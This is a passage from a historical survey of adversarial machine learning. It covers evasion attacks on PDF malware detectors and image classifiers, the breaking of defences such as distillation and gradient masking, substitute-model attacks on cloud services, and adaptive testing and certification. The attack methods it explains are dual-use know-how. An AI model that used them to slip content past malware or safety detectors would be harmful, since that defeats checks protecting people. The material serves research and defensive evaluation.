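and Biggio and colleagues' maximum-confidence attack is

minimise g(x) subject to d(x, x⁰) ≤ d_max.

### One detector, two attacks

Suppose a file detector uses three features. Features a and b measure suspicious content, and c measures content typical of harmless files. The score is g = 2a + 2b − c − 3. A malicious file at (3, 3, 0) scores 9, so the detector blocks it. The gradient (2, 2, −1) has length 3, so each unit of straight-line distance moved directly against it lowers the score by 3.

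The minimum-distance attack moves the file 3 units, to (1, 1, 1), where the score is 0. The attacker has to go slightly further to evade this detector, because it blocks a file that scores exactly 0. The maximum-confidence attack with a budget of 4 continues along the same line to (1/3, 1/3, 4/3), where the score is −3.

If the defender blocks every file that scores above −1, the detector catches the file at (1, 1, 1) but misses the one that scores −3. The stricter threshold also blocks any harmless files that score between −1 and 0, and the defender would have to block many more to catch a file that scores −3.

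The extra distance also helps an attacker who has only a copy of the detector. Suppose the real detector gives harmless content half as much weight as the copy does, so its score is 2a + 2b − 0.5c − 3. The file at (1, 1, 1) then scores 0.5 and is blocked, while the other file scores about −2.3 and gets through. For the same reason, the smallest changes that Szegedy and colleagues found transferred poorly between networks until the changes were enlarged.

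### When the attacker can only add

An attacker who can't remove content from the file has to leave a and b at 3 and raise c to 9, a change three times as long as the free attacker's. With a budget of 4, this attacker can lower the score only to 5, so no attack succeeds. If the detector counted any c above 8 as 8, no attack would succeed at any budget. Biggio and colleagues capped their keyword counts at 100 to limit the influence of unusual files. Their attack on a linear detector raised the most useful keyword to the cap and then started on the next one.

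The cost of this restriction depends on how one measures distance:

| Norm | Free attacker | Attacker who can only add | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 4.5 | 9 | 2 |
| L2 | 3 | 9 | 3 |
| L-infinity | 1.8 | 9 | 5 |

The free attacker gains most under L-infinity, because changing all three features by the same amount counts no more than changing one. The attacker who can only add can usefully change only one feature under any norm.

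A longer change can have a lower cost. If removing a unit of suspicious content costs the attacker 10 and adding a unit of harmless content costs 1, the free attacker's move to (1, 1, 1) costs 41, while raising c to 9 costs 9.

### How different the two problems are

For a linear score, the two problems are inverses of each other. In the example, a change of d units can lower the score to 9 − 3d, so reaching a score of s takes at least (9 − s)/3 units. A minimum-distance attack that had to reach −3 would stop at the same point as the maximum-confidence attack.

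If the score is a nonlinear function of the input, the two attacks can move the file in different directions. Suppose that one path crosses the boundary after 1 unit, into a region where the score never falls below −0.1, and a second path crosses it after 3 units and reaches −5 after 4. The minimum-distance attack stops in the first region, which the defender can eliminate by changing the threshold slightly. The maximum-confidence attack with a budget of 4 takes the second path.

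The two groups' calculations were more alike than the problems they stated. Szegedy and colleagues minimised c‖r‖ + loss, where c is now the weight on the size of the change. Any exact solution has the lowest loss among all changes of its own size or smaller, because any such change with a lower loss would have made the sum smaller. For each c, they were therefore solving a maximum-confidence problem without choosing a size limit in advance. Only their search for the best c turned this into a minimum-distance attack. Szegedy and colleagues used L-BFGS as their algorithm. Biggio and colleagues also listed it among the suitable methods, but chose plain gradient descent.

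Biggio and Roli describe a later extension of the maximum-confidence attack to classifiers with many classes, which have no single score to lower. The extended attack maximises the highest score of any wrong class minus the score of the right one. If a network scores a picture 6 for panda, 4 for gibbon and 1 for teapot, this difference starts at −2, and the attack succeeds once it is positive. An attacker who wants the answer "teapot" instead maximises the teapot score minus the highest of the others, which starts at −5.

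Gradient steps don't guarantee a solution to either problem. In *Adequacy of the Gradient-Descent Method for Classifier Evasion Attacks*, Han and Rubinstein (2017) trained two SVMs with RBF kernels on the same toy data. Both classified every test point correctly, but one had a much narrower kernel, which left large flat regions in its score. Starting from the same two points, the attack reached the boundary of the SVM with the wider kernel, but against the narrow-kernel SVM it moved away from the boundary or needed far more steps. The narrow kernel made inputs harder to attack by this method, but this doesn't show that there were no errors nearby.

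By 2017, researchers writing about security could combine the method of one 2013 paper with the objective of the other. Han and Rubinstein credit Biggio and his co-authors with the first use of gradient descent to make adversarial examples, but they define evasion as the smallest change that flips the label, as the other paper does. They also stopped each attack after 30 steps, because larger changes would be obvious to a person checking the inputs.

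### What distance stands for

Szegedy and colleagues used the distance between the original and altered inputs to represent how visible the change was to a person. Biggio and colleagues used it to represent the attacker's effort or expense, so the right measure depended on the application. A spammer might be willing to add several harmless words that every reader will notice. Someone studying an image network has good reason to avoid visible changes, because they may alter what the picture shows.

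If a picture of a panda looks the same after the attack, it still shows a panda, and any other answer is the network's mistake. The security paper's attack on digits produced a mixture of a 3 and a 7, and a classifier that calls such an image a 7 isn't obviously wrong. PDFs don't raise this difficulty, because a file whose malicious code still works is malicious however much harmless content surrounds it. A limit on the change therefore helps keep the correct label fixed in image research, while in malware research the working code fixes the label and the limit represents the attacker's effort.

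Goodfellow argued in 2018 that, even for images, the limit on how far an attacker can move an input should be as large as possible without changing the correct answer, rather than small enough to make the change invisible. He would like to test classifiers on every possible input, but people would have to label them all. A limit on distance lets researchers reuse the label of a nearby image. His measurements on MNIST digits show how the choice of norm can defeat this purpose. Under L2, the two closest images of different digits, a 4 and a 9, were 2.83 apart, while adding random noise to another 4 moved it 4.8 without turning it into a different digit. The distances under L-infinity were more sensible, at 0.3 for the noise and at least 0.76 between different digits.

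The two attacks of 2013 also changed images of digits by more similar amounts than the papers' most famous pictures suggest. The nearly invisible changes in Szegedy and colleagues' paper were made to colour photographs. For digits, Biggio and colleagues allowed a total change of 5,000 grey levels, or 19.6 if each pixel runs from 0 to 1. On Szegedy and colleagues' measure of typical change per pixel, that limit is between 0.025 and 0.16, depending on whether the attack spreads the change evenly or concentrates it in a few pixels. Szegedy and colleagues needed changes of between 0.058 and 0.14 for their own digits.

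### Which attack makes the better security test

Biggio and Roli consider it a misconception that adversarial examples should be as close as possible to the original. They argue that small changes are useful for studying a model's sensitivity, but that a real attacker would use the whole budget to make the model as wrong as possible. They therefore recommend maximum-confidence attacks at increasing budgets, plotted as a security evaluation curve. A designer can use this curve to see the most that performance should fall while changes stay below a given size. In their view, minimum-distance attacks can provide information only about an average change.

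That last criticism applies more to the averages Szegedy and colleagues published than to their attack. Suppose the smallest successful changes for four files are 1, 2, 3 and 10. The average, 4, does not show that an attacker with a budget of 3 can get three of the four files through. But counting how many of the individual distances fall within each budget gives the whole curve of success against budget, provided that the attack found the smallest changes. The distances do not show how far beyond the boundary an attacker could push each file, which matters if the defender moves the threshold or the attacker has only a copy of the model.

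An experiment with the vision system of iCub, a humanoid robot, shows why tests should include larger changes. In the version Biggio and Roli describe, a deep network turned each image into features, and an SVM used them to recognise 28 objects, such as cups and bottles of detergent. The researchers added a defence that rejected any image whose features were far from those of the training examples. It worked only against small changes, so a test limited to those would have made it seem much better than it was. With larger changes, the altered image's features became indistinguishable from those of the object the attacker had chosen, although the picture still looked nothing like that object.

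### Aims, data and knowledge

| | Biggio and colleagues | Szegedy and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Measure how well detectors withstand deliberate evasion | Understand what neural networks learn |
| Data | PDF files; handwritten 3s and 7s | Photographs; YouTube images; all ten handwritten digits |
| Models | SVMs and small neural networks | Deep networks, with linear classifiers for comparison |
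| Knowledge used | Everything, or only the features and type of classifier plus similar data | Everything about the model under attack |
| Main distance | L1 | L2 |
| Allowed changes | Pixels within their normal range; keywords only added | Pixels within their normal range |
| Main measure | Share of malicious files missed at each budget | Average size of successful changes |

Both papers used gradients with respect to the input, tested their attacks on MNIST digits, and found that an attack built on one model could work on another. Biggio and colleagues used this transfer to imitate an attacker with limited knowledge, whereas Szegedy and colleagues treated it as a clue to what models have in common.

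Both papers also use the term "blind spots", but with different meanings. Biggio and colleagues meant regions with little training data that a detector accepts as legitimate, while the blind spots that Szegedy and colleagues described lay right beside ordinary images.

### Evidence for independent discovery

The security paper is very unlikely to have borrowed from Szegedy and colleagues, whose paper went online only in late 2013. It appeared in the regular proceedings of ECML PKDD, a European conference on machine learning and data mining held in Prague from 23 to 27 September that year. The conference's *New Publication Model* gave that track a single deadline in April. *Important Conference Deadlines*, a calendar kept by a group at TU Darmstadt in Germany, lists 22 April for submissions and 28 June for final versions.

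Biggio and Roli trace the attack to Šrndić and Laskov's claim about their PDF detector, though a private tip is conceivable. Biggio and Roli had already treated the evasion of linear classifiers as an optimisation problem, and using the gradient let them extend the idea to nonlinear ones. The 2013 paper cites Polina Golland's "discriminative directions" for kernel classifiers, presented at the machine-learning conference NIPS, as a source for its use of gradients.

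Borrowing in the other direction was possible, since the paper by Szegedy and colleagues appeared about three months after the Prague conference. The best evidence against it is the 2012 email from Bengio that Goodfellow mentions. In Scale AI's interview *Christian Szegedy*, Szegedy also says that he and his manager planned their paper on blind spots a year before the joint paper, which fits the date of the email.

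These accounts come from people with a stake in the credit, and Goodfellow gives the email's date but doesn't quote it. The email supports an early date for Szegedy's basic finding, but doesn't establish when the group ran each experiment in the final paper, including those on transfer. Biggio and Roli would gain most from showing that Szegedy's group had borrowed from theirs, yet they call the two papers a "parallel discovery". Neither paper cites the other, and the security paper's only reference from neural-network research is a 1995 comparison of digit recognisers.

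The evidence that the two groups worked independently is therefore good. Deep learning researchers could still easily have come across the security paper, because it appeared at ECML/PKDD, which is billed as Europe's leading conference on machine learning and data mining. But it was one of 124 papers that the proceedings track accepted that year.

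## Failed defences and the adoption of security testing, 2015 to 2020

By 2015 researchers knew that neural networks were easy to fool, but nobody had a good way to protect them. The adversarial training of 2014 helped mainly against the attack used in training. Over the next five years researchers published many other defences, and most of them failed once someone designed an attack for them. Several of the people who broke them came from computer security.

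### Defensive distillation

*Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (2015), by Nicolas Papernot, Patrick McDaniel and colleagues, proposed a defence that used no adversarial examples. It adapted distillation, a method for training a small network to imitate a large one. Papernot and McDaniel, security researchers at Pennsylvania State University, had driverless cars, content filters and malware detectors in mind.

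The last layer of a classifier gives each class a number, its logit. The softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

T is called the temperature and is normally 1. Suppose there are two classes with logits 6 and 0. The first class has a probability of 99.8% when T is 1, but only 51.5% when T is 100. Defensive distillation has four steps:

1. Train a network at a high temperature, such as 100.
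2. Record the probabilities it gives each training image. A badly written 7 might get 60% for "7" and 40% for "1".
3. Train a second network of the same design on these probabilities instead of the plain labels, at the same temperature.
4. Set the temperature back to 1 and use the second network.

Papernot and colleagues reasoned that attackers rely on large gradients. For fixed logits, raising the temperature makes the gradient of the probabilities smaller, and they expected the network to stay insensitive to small input changes after the temperature came down again. They called this an intuition that needed further analysis.

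The defence did very well in its main tests, but these used a single attack, which Papernot and others had developed before the defence existed. For each of 100 images, the attack tried to produce all nine wrong labels by changing at most 112 features. The defence cut the attack's success rate from 95.89% to 0.45% on MNIST digits, and from 87.89% to 5.11% on CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes. It changed accuracy on ordinary images by less than 1.4 percentage points and shrank some gradients by a factor of 10³⁰.

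### Carlini and Wagner's attack

David Wagner, who had described mimicry attacks on intrusion detectors in 2002, was now working at Berkeley with a doctoral student, Nicholas Carlini. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) found that distillation stopped the existing attacks but did not remove the adversarial examples.

The change of temperature caused the problem. For 99.8% confidence at a temperature of 100, a network needs logits 600 apart, instead of 6 at a temperature of 1. In Carlini and Wagner's measurements, the total size of a network's logits averaged 5.8 without distillation and 482 with it. When the temperature returns to 1, a gap of 600 gives the losing class a probability of about 10⁻²⁶⁰. A computer using 32-bit numbers rounds both this probability and the gradient to zero, so an attack that follows the gradient doesn't move. The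 decision boundary, where the two logits are equal, is in the same place at any temperature.

An attacker who knows about the defence can divide the logits by 100 before applying the softmax. This made the L-BFGS attack of 2013 work again. The fast gradient sign method still failed, and Carlini and Wagner couldn't explain why.

Their own attack avoids the softmax. For a chosen wrong class t, it solves

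minimise ‖x′ − x‖₂² + c · f(x′), where f(x′) = max(maxᵢ≠ₜ Z(x′)ᵢ − Z(x′)ₜ, −κ)

and Z(x′)ᵢ is the logit of class i. If the target class has a logit of 4 and the best of the others has 7, f is 3 and the attack tries to close the gap. Suppose κ is 0. Once the target class is ahead, f stays at zero and, as *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) explains, the attack can concentrate on making the change smaller. The original 2013 attack had the same structure but used a loss based on the probabilities. Carlini and Wagner also made versions for the L0 and L-infinity norms.

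All three versions of the attack succeeded on every image tried, with or without distillation. With distillation, the average L2 change needed to produce a randomly chosen wrong label rose from 1.76 to 2.2 on MNIST and from 0.33 to 0.60 on CIFAR-10. Carlini and Wagner concluded that distillation added almost no value. This slightly overstates the case for CIFAR-10, where the change nearly doubled, but 0.60 is still very small. When they reran the earlier attack at different temperatures, its success fell as the temperature rose, as Papernot's group had found, but temperature made no difference to the new L2 attack.

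Carlini and Wagner also broke the defence without using its gradients. Raising κ, a parameter of their attack, makes the attack continue until the target class is ahead by a wide margin. The attack still minimises distance but gains some of the confidence of a maximum-confidence attack. Nearly all adversarial examples transferred between two ordinary networks when κ was 20. All of them transferred from an ordinary network to a distilled one, but only when κ was raised to 40. Carlini and Wagner recommended that anyone proposing a defence run this transfer test as well as a strong direct attack.

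### Substitute models and gradient masking

Papernot's own group had meanwhile shown that attackers could do without the target's gradients. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016), Papernot, Goodfellow, Jha and colleagues attacked models that they could reach only over the internet and that returned only a label. Their attack trains a surrogate model, which they called a substitute. Unlike the 2013 surrogate attack on PDF detectors, it requires the attacker to supply very little data.

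For one test, the researchers drew 100 digits with a laptop trackpad and had the target label them. They trained a small network, the substitute, on those labels. They then used the substitute's gradient to shift every pixel of each image by 0.1 in the direction that increased its score for the assigned label. This produced 100 new images in regions where the substitute's output changed quickly, and the target labelled those too. Each round doubled the collection, which held 6,400 images after six rounds. The researchers had also tried having the target label random noise, but this hadn't worked.

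The target was a digit classifier, about 95% accurate, that the online deep learning service MetaMind had trained automatically on 50,000 MNIST images. The substitute built from the trackpad drawings classified 67% of ordinary test digits correctly, yet the target misclassified 78.72% of the adversarial examples made with it. With a substitute that started from 150 MNIST images, the figure was 84.24%. Similar attacks on classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google succeeded 96.19% and 88.94% of the time, respectively.

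The MetaMind attack changed each pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is easy to see, although people could still read the digits. The researchers had created the target models themselves, through their own accounts, so they showed that the companies' services produced models an outsider could fool, but they didn't attack a product in use. The companies learned of the attack from the researchers. *Transferability in Machine Learning*, also from 2016, extended the method to other kinds of model. It reports that neural networks and logistic regression, a linear method, both made usable substitutes for every kind tested except decision trees.

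Substitute models exposed a weakness in defences such as distillation. Hiding the target's gradient has no effect on the gradient of a substitute trained by the attacker. Papernot and others introduced the term "gradient masking" for defences that leave an attacker without useful gradients. The survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) notes that distillation can be seen as an example.

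### Ten detectors, and the order of moves

Some researchers tried to detect and reject attacked images instead of classifying them correctly. Carlini and Wagner tested ten such detectors in a 2017 paper at AISec, the security workshop on machine learning, and defeated all of them. They considered an attacker who didn't know there was a detector, one who knew everything about it, and one who knew the method but not the trained detector's weights. When the detector was a neural network, for example, they treated "rejected" as one more class and attacked the classifier and detector together. Some of the differences between attacked and normal images on MNIST also disappeared on CIFAR-10.

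The detectors' designers had mostly studied adversarial examples from existing attacks, but an attacker who knows what a detector looks for can design a new attack to evade it. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) estimates that almost no defences were tested with such adaptive attacks in 2017.

Security engineers assume that the attacker studies a published or installed system before choosing an attack. A test should follow the same order, with the defence complete before anyone designs the attack. If the defender then changes the defence, the attacker can try again. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) point out in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that this puts the defender at a disadvantage, because the defender has to show that no permitted attack works, while a single successful attack refutes the defence.

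Athalye and colleagues therefore recommend counting an image as safe only if every attack on it fails. Suppose two attacks each fool a network on half of the test images, but on different halves. An attacker who picks the better attack for each image always succeeds, although a table listing the attacks separately would show 50% accuracy against each. They also think it meaningless to limit the attacker's computing time to a few thousand steps, because a defence that makes an attack take ten seconds instead of one doesn't make the network more robust.

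### Training against the strongest available attack

In June 2017 a group at MIT wrote this order of moves into the training objective. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, looked for the weights θ that solve

min over θ of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

L is the loss, S is the set of permitted changes, and E is the average over images x and their labels y. The defender chooses the weights, and then the attacker, who knows them, chooses the worst change for each image. If the resulting average loss is close to zero, hardly any permitted attack can succeed. Statisticians had studied problems of this form since the 1940s, and the security researchers' worst-case training for SVMs had a similar aim.

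The inner problem is an attack. The MIT group solved it approximately by projected gradient descent, or PGD:

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y)))

This is a maximum-confidence attack similar to the one Biggio and colleagues used on PDF detectors in 2013, with Π as the projection. But it starts at a random point within the permitted region and uses only the signs of the gradient, so each step changes every pixel by α. Suppose a pixel has a value of 100 and may change by at most 8. If the random start puts it at 103 and each step adds 2, it moves to 105 and then 107, and the projection then limits it to 108.

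PGD is not guaranteed to find the worst change, because the loss has many separate peaks. The MIT group therefore ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The peaks it found were far apart but nearly equal in height, though a rare, much higher peak could still exist. The group conjectured that no other attack relying only on gradients would find much higher peaks, so a network that resisted PGD should resist all such attacks. They compared this to cryptography, where a system only has to withstand opponents with realistic computing power.

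To solve the outer problem, they trained the network on the attacked images instead of the originals. Danskin's theorem justifies this if the attack finds the exact maximum and the loss is smooth enough. Neither condition holds for these networks, but in practice the loss on attacked images fell steadily.

Two further findings help to explain why earlier adversarial training had disappointed. First, when the permitted change was large, networks trained with the one-step fast gradient sign method learned to handle the limited range of examples it produces but had no resistance to PGD. Second, a small network that could classify ordinary digits well sometimes learned nothing useful when trained against PGD, and gave every image the same label. A boundary that must stay some distance from every training image is more complicated than one that only separates the classes, so the network needs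 more capacity to represent it.

The final networks had the following accuracy:

| Attack | MNIST, changes up to 0.3 | CIFAR-10, changes up to 8 of 255 levels |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.8% | 87.3% |
| Fast gradient sign | 95.6% | 56.1% |
| Strongest PGD attack reported | 89.3% | 45.8% |
| PGD examples from a separately trained copy | 95.7% | 64.2% |

The CIFAR-10 network was somewhat less accurate on unaltered images than the same design with normal training, which reached 95.2%. Mądry and colleagues described its robustness as "still far from satisfactory". They published their code and invited other researchers to attack the networks.

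### Nine defences at one conference

*Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes the next spring's International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), one of the main deep learning conferences, as "teeming with defense methods". Athalye and colleagues examined the nine accepted papers that claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof. They found that seven relied on obfuscated gradients, their term for gradient masking caused by the design of the defence itself. They broke six of the seven completely and one partly, within the limits each paper had set on the attacker.

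They found three kinds of obfuscation. In the first, shattered gradients, part of the defence has no usable gradient. Thermometer encoding, for example, replaces a pixel value of 0.66 with the list 1111110000, which has a 1 for each tenth that the value exceeds. A value of 0.68 gives the same list, so a tiny change to the pixel has no effect and the gradient is zero. Athalye and colleagues ran the real defence to get the network's output, but replaced the encoding's step function with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient. They called this Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation. The method also works against a program that cleans up an image before classification. Because the program returns nearly the same image, the attacker can compute the gradient as if it left the image unchanged.

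The second kind of obfuscation comes from randomness. One defence resized each image by a random amount and added a random border, so a change that worked for one size might fail for the next. But an attacker can average the gradient over many random draws and look for a change that works for most of them. The defence's designers had dismissed a similar attack as "computationally impossible". Lowd and Meek had already doubted in 2005 that randomness would protect a spam filter.

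In the third kind, the defence runs a long calculation before classifying the image, and the gradient shrinks to nothing or explodes on the way back through it. PixelDefend and Defense-GAN tried to move an attacked image back towards the kind of image their models had learned to generate. Skipping the long calculation when computing the gradient was enough to defeat PixelDefend. For Defense-GAN, the researchers found adversarial examples among the images that the generator could produce. A perfect version of the defence would have left these images unchanged, but the real version altered them, so the researchers had to use another attack, which succeeded only 45% of the time.

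| Defence | Images | Accuracy under attack in the original paper | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 80% | 30% |
| Cropping, quilting and other transformations | ImageNet | over 60% for the best | 0% |
| Random resizing and borders | ImageNet | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% |

The two papers that survived both used forms of adversarial training. Athalye and colleagues measured 47% accuracy for the MIT group's CIFAR-10 network, so they couldn't refute the group's claim. Gradient attacks on the network sometimes succeeded, which suggests that its gradients were still informative. The MIT group had already tested it against attacks that used many steps, repeated random starts and transferred examples, and had claimed less than many others. Its claim covered only L-infinity changes of a certain size,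 and Athalye and colleagues warned that adversarial training gave limited protection under other norms and was hard to carry out on ImageNet. The other paper claimed only about 16% accuracy for changes half as large, for which the MIT group's method reached over 70%.

Thermometer encoding made adversarial training worse. Its designers had trained the network against a weak attack, so it had learned to resist only that attack, and its accuracy of 30% was well below the MIT network's. They could have seen a problem in their own tests, where a black-box attack using examples transferred from another network had reduced accuracy to 67%, while their white-box attack, with far more information, had left it at 80%. An attacker can always ignore extra information, so a white-box attack that does worse than a black-box one must be a poor attack.

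Athalye and colleagues listed other signs of this kind. An attack that takes many small steps should do at least as well as one that takes a single large step, and random guessing shouldn't find errors that a gradient attack misses. Allowing larger changes to the image should help the attacker, and allowing unlimited changes should make the attack succeed on every image, since the attacker could replace the image altogether.

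### Thirteen defences that had passed adaptive tests

Researchers took much of this advice. According to Tramèr and colleagues, about a third of the defences examined in 2018 came with adaptive attacks, and by 2020 nearly all new ones did. To check how good these tests were, Tramèr and colleagues picked thirteen defences from three leading conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, each illustrating a different idea. They read each paper and its code, wrote down why the defence might fail, and attacked it. They reduced the accuracy of all thirteen, in most cases to that of an undefended network. They also offered to share their attacks with the designers, who agreed in all but one case that the attacks worked.

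One defence, k-Winners-Take-All, was designed to make the gradient useless to attackers. Each layer kept only its largest outputs and set the rest to zero, so a tiny change to the image could switch a different set of units on. This made the network's score change abruptly, and the gradient at one point did not predict the score a short distance away. A new attack smoothed out these jumps by averaging the gradient over 20,000 randomly shifted copies of the image. It reduced accuracy under attack from the 13.1% claimed in the original paper to 0% for the plain version, and from 50.0% to 0.16% for the version with adversarial training.

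Another defence added random noise to an image and measured how the logits changed, on the assumption that adversarial examples are more fragile than ordinary images. Its designers reported that it caught 71.4% of attacks. Tramèr and colleagues noticed that it worked because existing attacks produced unusual examples. Minimum-distance attacks stop right next to the decision boundary, where noise easily flips the label, while maximum-confidence attacks produce abnormally high confidence. Tramèr and colleagues picked an ordinary image of another class and altered the attacked image until its logits matched those of the ordinary image. The defence then caught 17% of the attacks, and none after they also made the logits match when noise was added.

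A third defence used so much randomness that it misclassified 5% to 10% of unaltered images on any given attempt. An attacker could submit the same unaltered image repeatedly until the defence misclassified it.

Breaking the thirteen defences required no new techniques. The original testers had often reused an attack that had broken an earlier defence, without checking whether it suited theirs, or had built an attack so complicated that it was hard to tell why it failed. The successful attacks were consistently simpler. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks can't be automated, and researchers later found the same problem in defences for language models. Tramèr's group did not say that the ideas behind the defences were worthless, only that the tests hadn't shown them to work. People who hope to publish a defence also have a conflict of interest when they have to try to break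 it.

### Guidelines

In 2019 Carlini, Athalye, Papernot, Goodfellow, Mądry and others published *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, guidelines with a checklist. They asked researchers to state a threat model, attack the finished defence with full knowledge of it, and release the code. They also recommended plotting accuracy against the size of the permitted change, the security evaluation curve that the Cagliari group had used for years. Tramèr and colleagues criticised the k-Winners-Take-All paper for omitting such a plot, because the plot would have made gradient masking easier to spot.

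The guidelines gave three reasons for studying adversarial examples: to defend against real attackers, to measure how a system behaves in the worst case, and to compare machine perception with human perception. A researcher with either of the last two aims can assume an all-knowing attacker for measurement without believing that one exists. Critics, however, doubted whether tests with tiny changes to inputs were very informative about security.

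### Proofs instead of attacks

Testing can show only that the attacks tried so far have failed. A certified defence comes with a proof that no change within a certain limit can alter the answer. For a linear classifier the proof is easy. The classifier of 3s and 7s described earlier had 784 weights of 0.1 or −0.1 and gave one image a score of 5. Changing every pixel by up to ε moves the score by at most 78.4ε, so no attack with ε below about 0.063 can succeed on that image.

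Calculating exactly how far a deep network's output can move when its input changes usually takes too much computation, so researchers work with an upper limit instead. Multiplying the limits for each layer soon gives a figure too large to be useful, as it did for AlexNet. Several groups therefore trained networks specifically so that these limits would be close to the exact values.

Randomised smoothing, which Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter developed in 2019, works on much larger networks. It adds random noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of an image and takes the network's most common answer. If that answer has a probability p above one half, no change to the image with an L2 norm below σΦ⁻¹(p) can alter the result, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, the limit is 0.64. In practice p is estimated from samples,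 so the certificate has a small chance of being wrong. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues certified correct answers for 49% of images against changes with an L2 norm of up to 0.5. Spread evenly over a photograph, a change of 0.5 shifts each colour value by about a third of one level on the usual scale of 0 to 255.

### The record since 2020

In 2020 Francesco Croce, Matthias Hein and colleagues set up RobustBench, a public ranking of defended image classifiers. It tests every entry with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, and also accepts adaptive attacks that lower an entry's score. Masking gradients could easily defeat a fixed test, so the general rules exclude networks that have mostly zero gradients, answer at random, or run an optimisation loop before answering. These exclusions correspond closely to the three kinds of obfuscated gradients.

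The leading entries have extended the MIT group's method with larger networks and huge numbers of artificially generated training images. In 2024 Brian Bartoldson and colleagues reported 74% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under the same limit of 8 brightness levels, up from 46% in 2017. They estimated that human accuracy would level off at around 90%, because some of the attacked images no longer clearly show the original object. The improvement since 2017 had closed more than half of the gap to that estimate, but only for one kind of change to very small images in ten classes.

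### People and venues

The distillation defence and the attack that broke it both appeared at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a leading security conference, while the 2018 study of obfuscated gradients appeared at ICML. Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow worked together on CleverHans, a free library of attacks, and Carlini and Wagner used its code to compare their attack with Papernot's. Carlini and Mądry worked together on the thirteen-defence study two years after Carlini had tried to break Mądry's defence.

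Carlini and Wagner came to the subject from computer security, but they did not at first connect the two lines of work. In their 2016 paper, they credited Szegedy and colleagues with discovering adversarial examples and did not cite the 2013 attack on PDF detectors, which came from their own field. They cited both in their 2018 paper with Athalye.

Joint meetings followed, including the Deep Learning and Security Workshop, which began in 2018 alongside the IEEE symposium. In 2023 the subject got its own conference, the IEEE Conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning (SaTML), which Papernot helped to found.

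## The dispute over priority, realism and purpose

Despite joint work, researchers disagreed about who deserved credit for adversarial examples, whether tests using tiny changes to inputs had much to do with real attackers, and why the examples exist. People from the same field often took opposite sides.

### Who found what first

In *Wild Patterns*, put online in December 2017, Biggio and Roli counted more than 150 papers on defences against adversarial examples that had gone online in the previous two years. They complained that many recent papers implicitly dated the field from 2014, when Szegedy's paper appeared at a conference, and pointed to a decade of earlier attacks, workshops and journal articles. They cite eleven papers that make this mistake, eight from computer security and three from computer vision. The eight include the distillation defence and the substitute-model attack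 from Papernot's group. Going by this list, security researchers were at least as likely as outsiders to overlook the earlier work.

Biggio and Roli also name techniques that they think deep learning researchers rediscovered, including the attack through a surrogate model. They argue that the 2016 substitute-model attack by Papernot's group was essentially their own 2013 limited-knowledge attack on PDF detectors. The central idea is the same, but Papernot's group refined it to need far less data. Biggio and Roli acknowledge this refinement but point out that nobody had compared it with active learning, an established family of methods for choosing which examples to have labelled.

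Another priority claim concerns the attack by repeated gradient steps and projection, which the Cagliari group used in 2013 and Mądry and colleagues made standard in 2017. The claim is sound for the attack itself, but not for its use in training large networks or for the tests of whether it finds nearly the worst possible change.

Goodfellow says that Szegedy's group was the first to observe transferability, while Biggio and Roli say they ran the first experiment on it. Their PDF paper came out first, but only Szegedy's group showed transfer between different kinds of model.

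There is less disagreement about the main discovery. In a keynote lecture at the Deep Learning and Security Workshop in 2018, Goodfellow acknowledged that Biggio's paper had appeared first and described the two papers as concurrent work. He said Szegedy's result made deep learning researchers pay attention. Biggio and Roli agree that it aroused enormous interest, and they cite one of Goodfellow's talks to support their account of a parallel discovery. Their timeline makes the gap between the two papers look wider than it was, because it uses peer-reviewed publication dates and so places Szegedy's paper in 2014, although the paper had been online since December 2013.

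The complaint about citations is fair for the early years. The first papers by Szegedy's group and Goodfellow's cited no security research, and Carlini and Wagner cited the PDF attack in 2018 but not in 2016. In 2019, a paper from Mądry's group at MIT cited both Biggio and Szegedy in its first paragraph as sources for adversarial examples. These are only a few papers, but they are among the most influential. Biggio and Roli also have a personal interest in the complaint, since much of the neglected work was their own.

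### A definition that kept moving

How much credit the spam researchers deserve depends partly on what counts as an adversarial example. The definition changed several times:

| Source | What counts as an adversarial example |
|---|---|
| Szegedy and colleagues, 2013 | An image with a hardly perceptible change that makes a network misclassify it |
| Goodfellow and colleagues, 2014 | An example from the dataset with a small change, chosen to do the most harm |
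| Mądry and colleagues, 2017 | A misclassified input that is almost indistinguishable from natural data |
| Biggio and Roli, 2017 | An input carefully altered to mislead a system at test time |
| Goodfellow, 2018 | Any input that an attacker has intentionally designed to cause a mistake |

A mortgage advertisement with "schedule" and "lunch" added at the bottom is not an adversarial example under the 2013 definition, because anyone can see the added words, but it is one under Goodfellow's later definition. Under the later definition, the subject is at least as old as the first attacks on spam filters. Biggio and Roli use the term in this wider sense when they call the altered spam of 2004 and 2005 the first adversarial examples against linear classifiers.

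Goodfellow developed his definition with colleagues for a 2017 blog post at OpenAI. He admits that no definition is standard, but having coined the term, he feels "somewhat within my rights to push a definition". His definition drops the requirement that the change be small. It measures mistakes against the correct answer rather than what people perceive, since people fall for optical illusions too. It also requires only that an adversarial example be intended to fool the model. If the example had to succeed, the error rate on adversarial examples would be 100% by definition, and researchers couldn't use that rate to compare defences.

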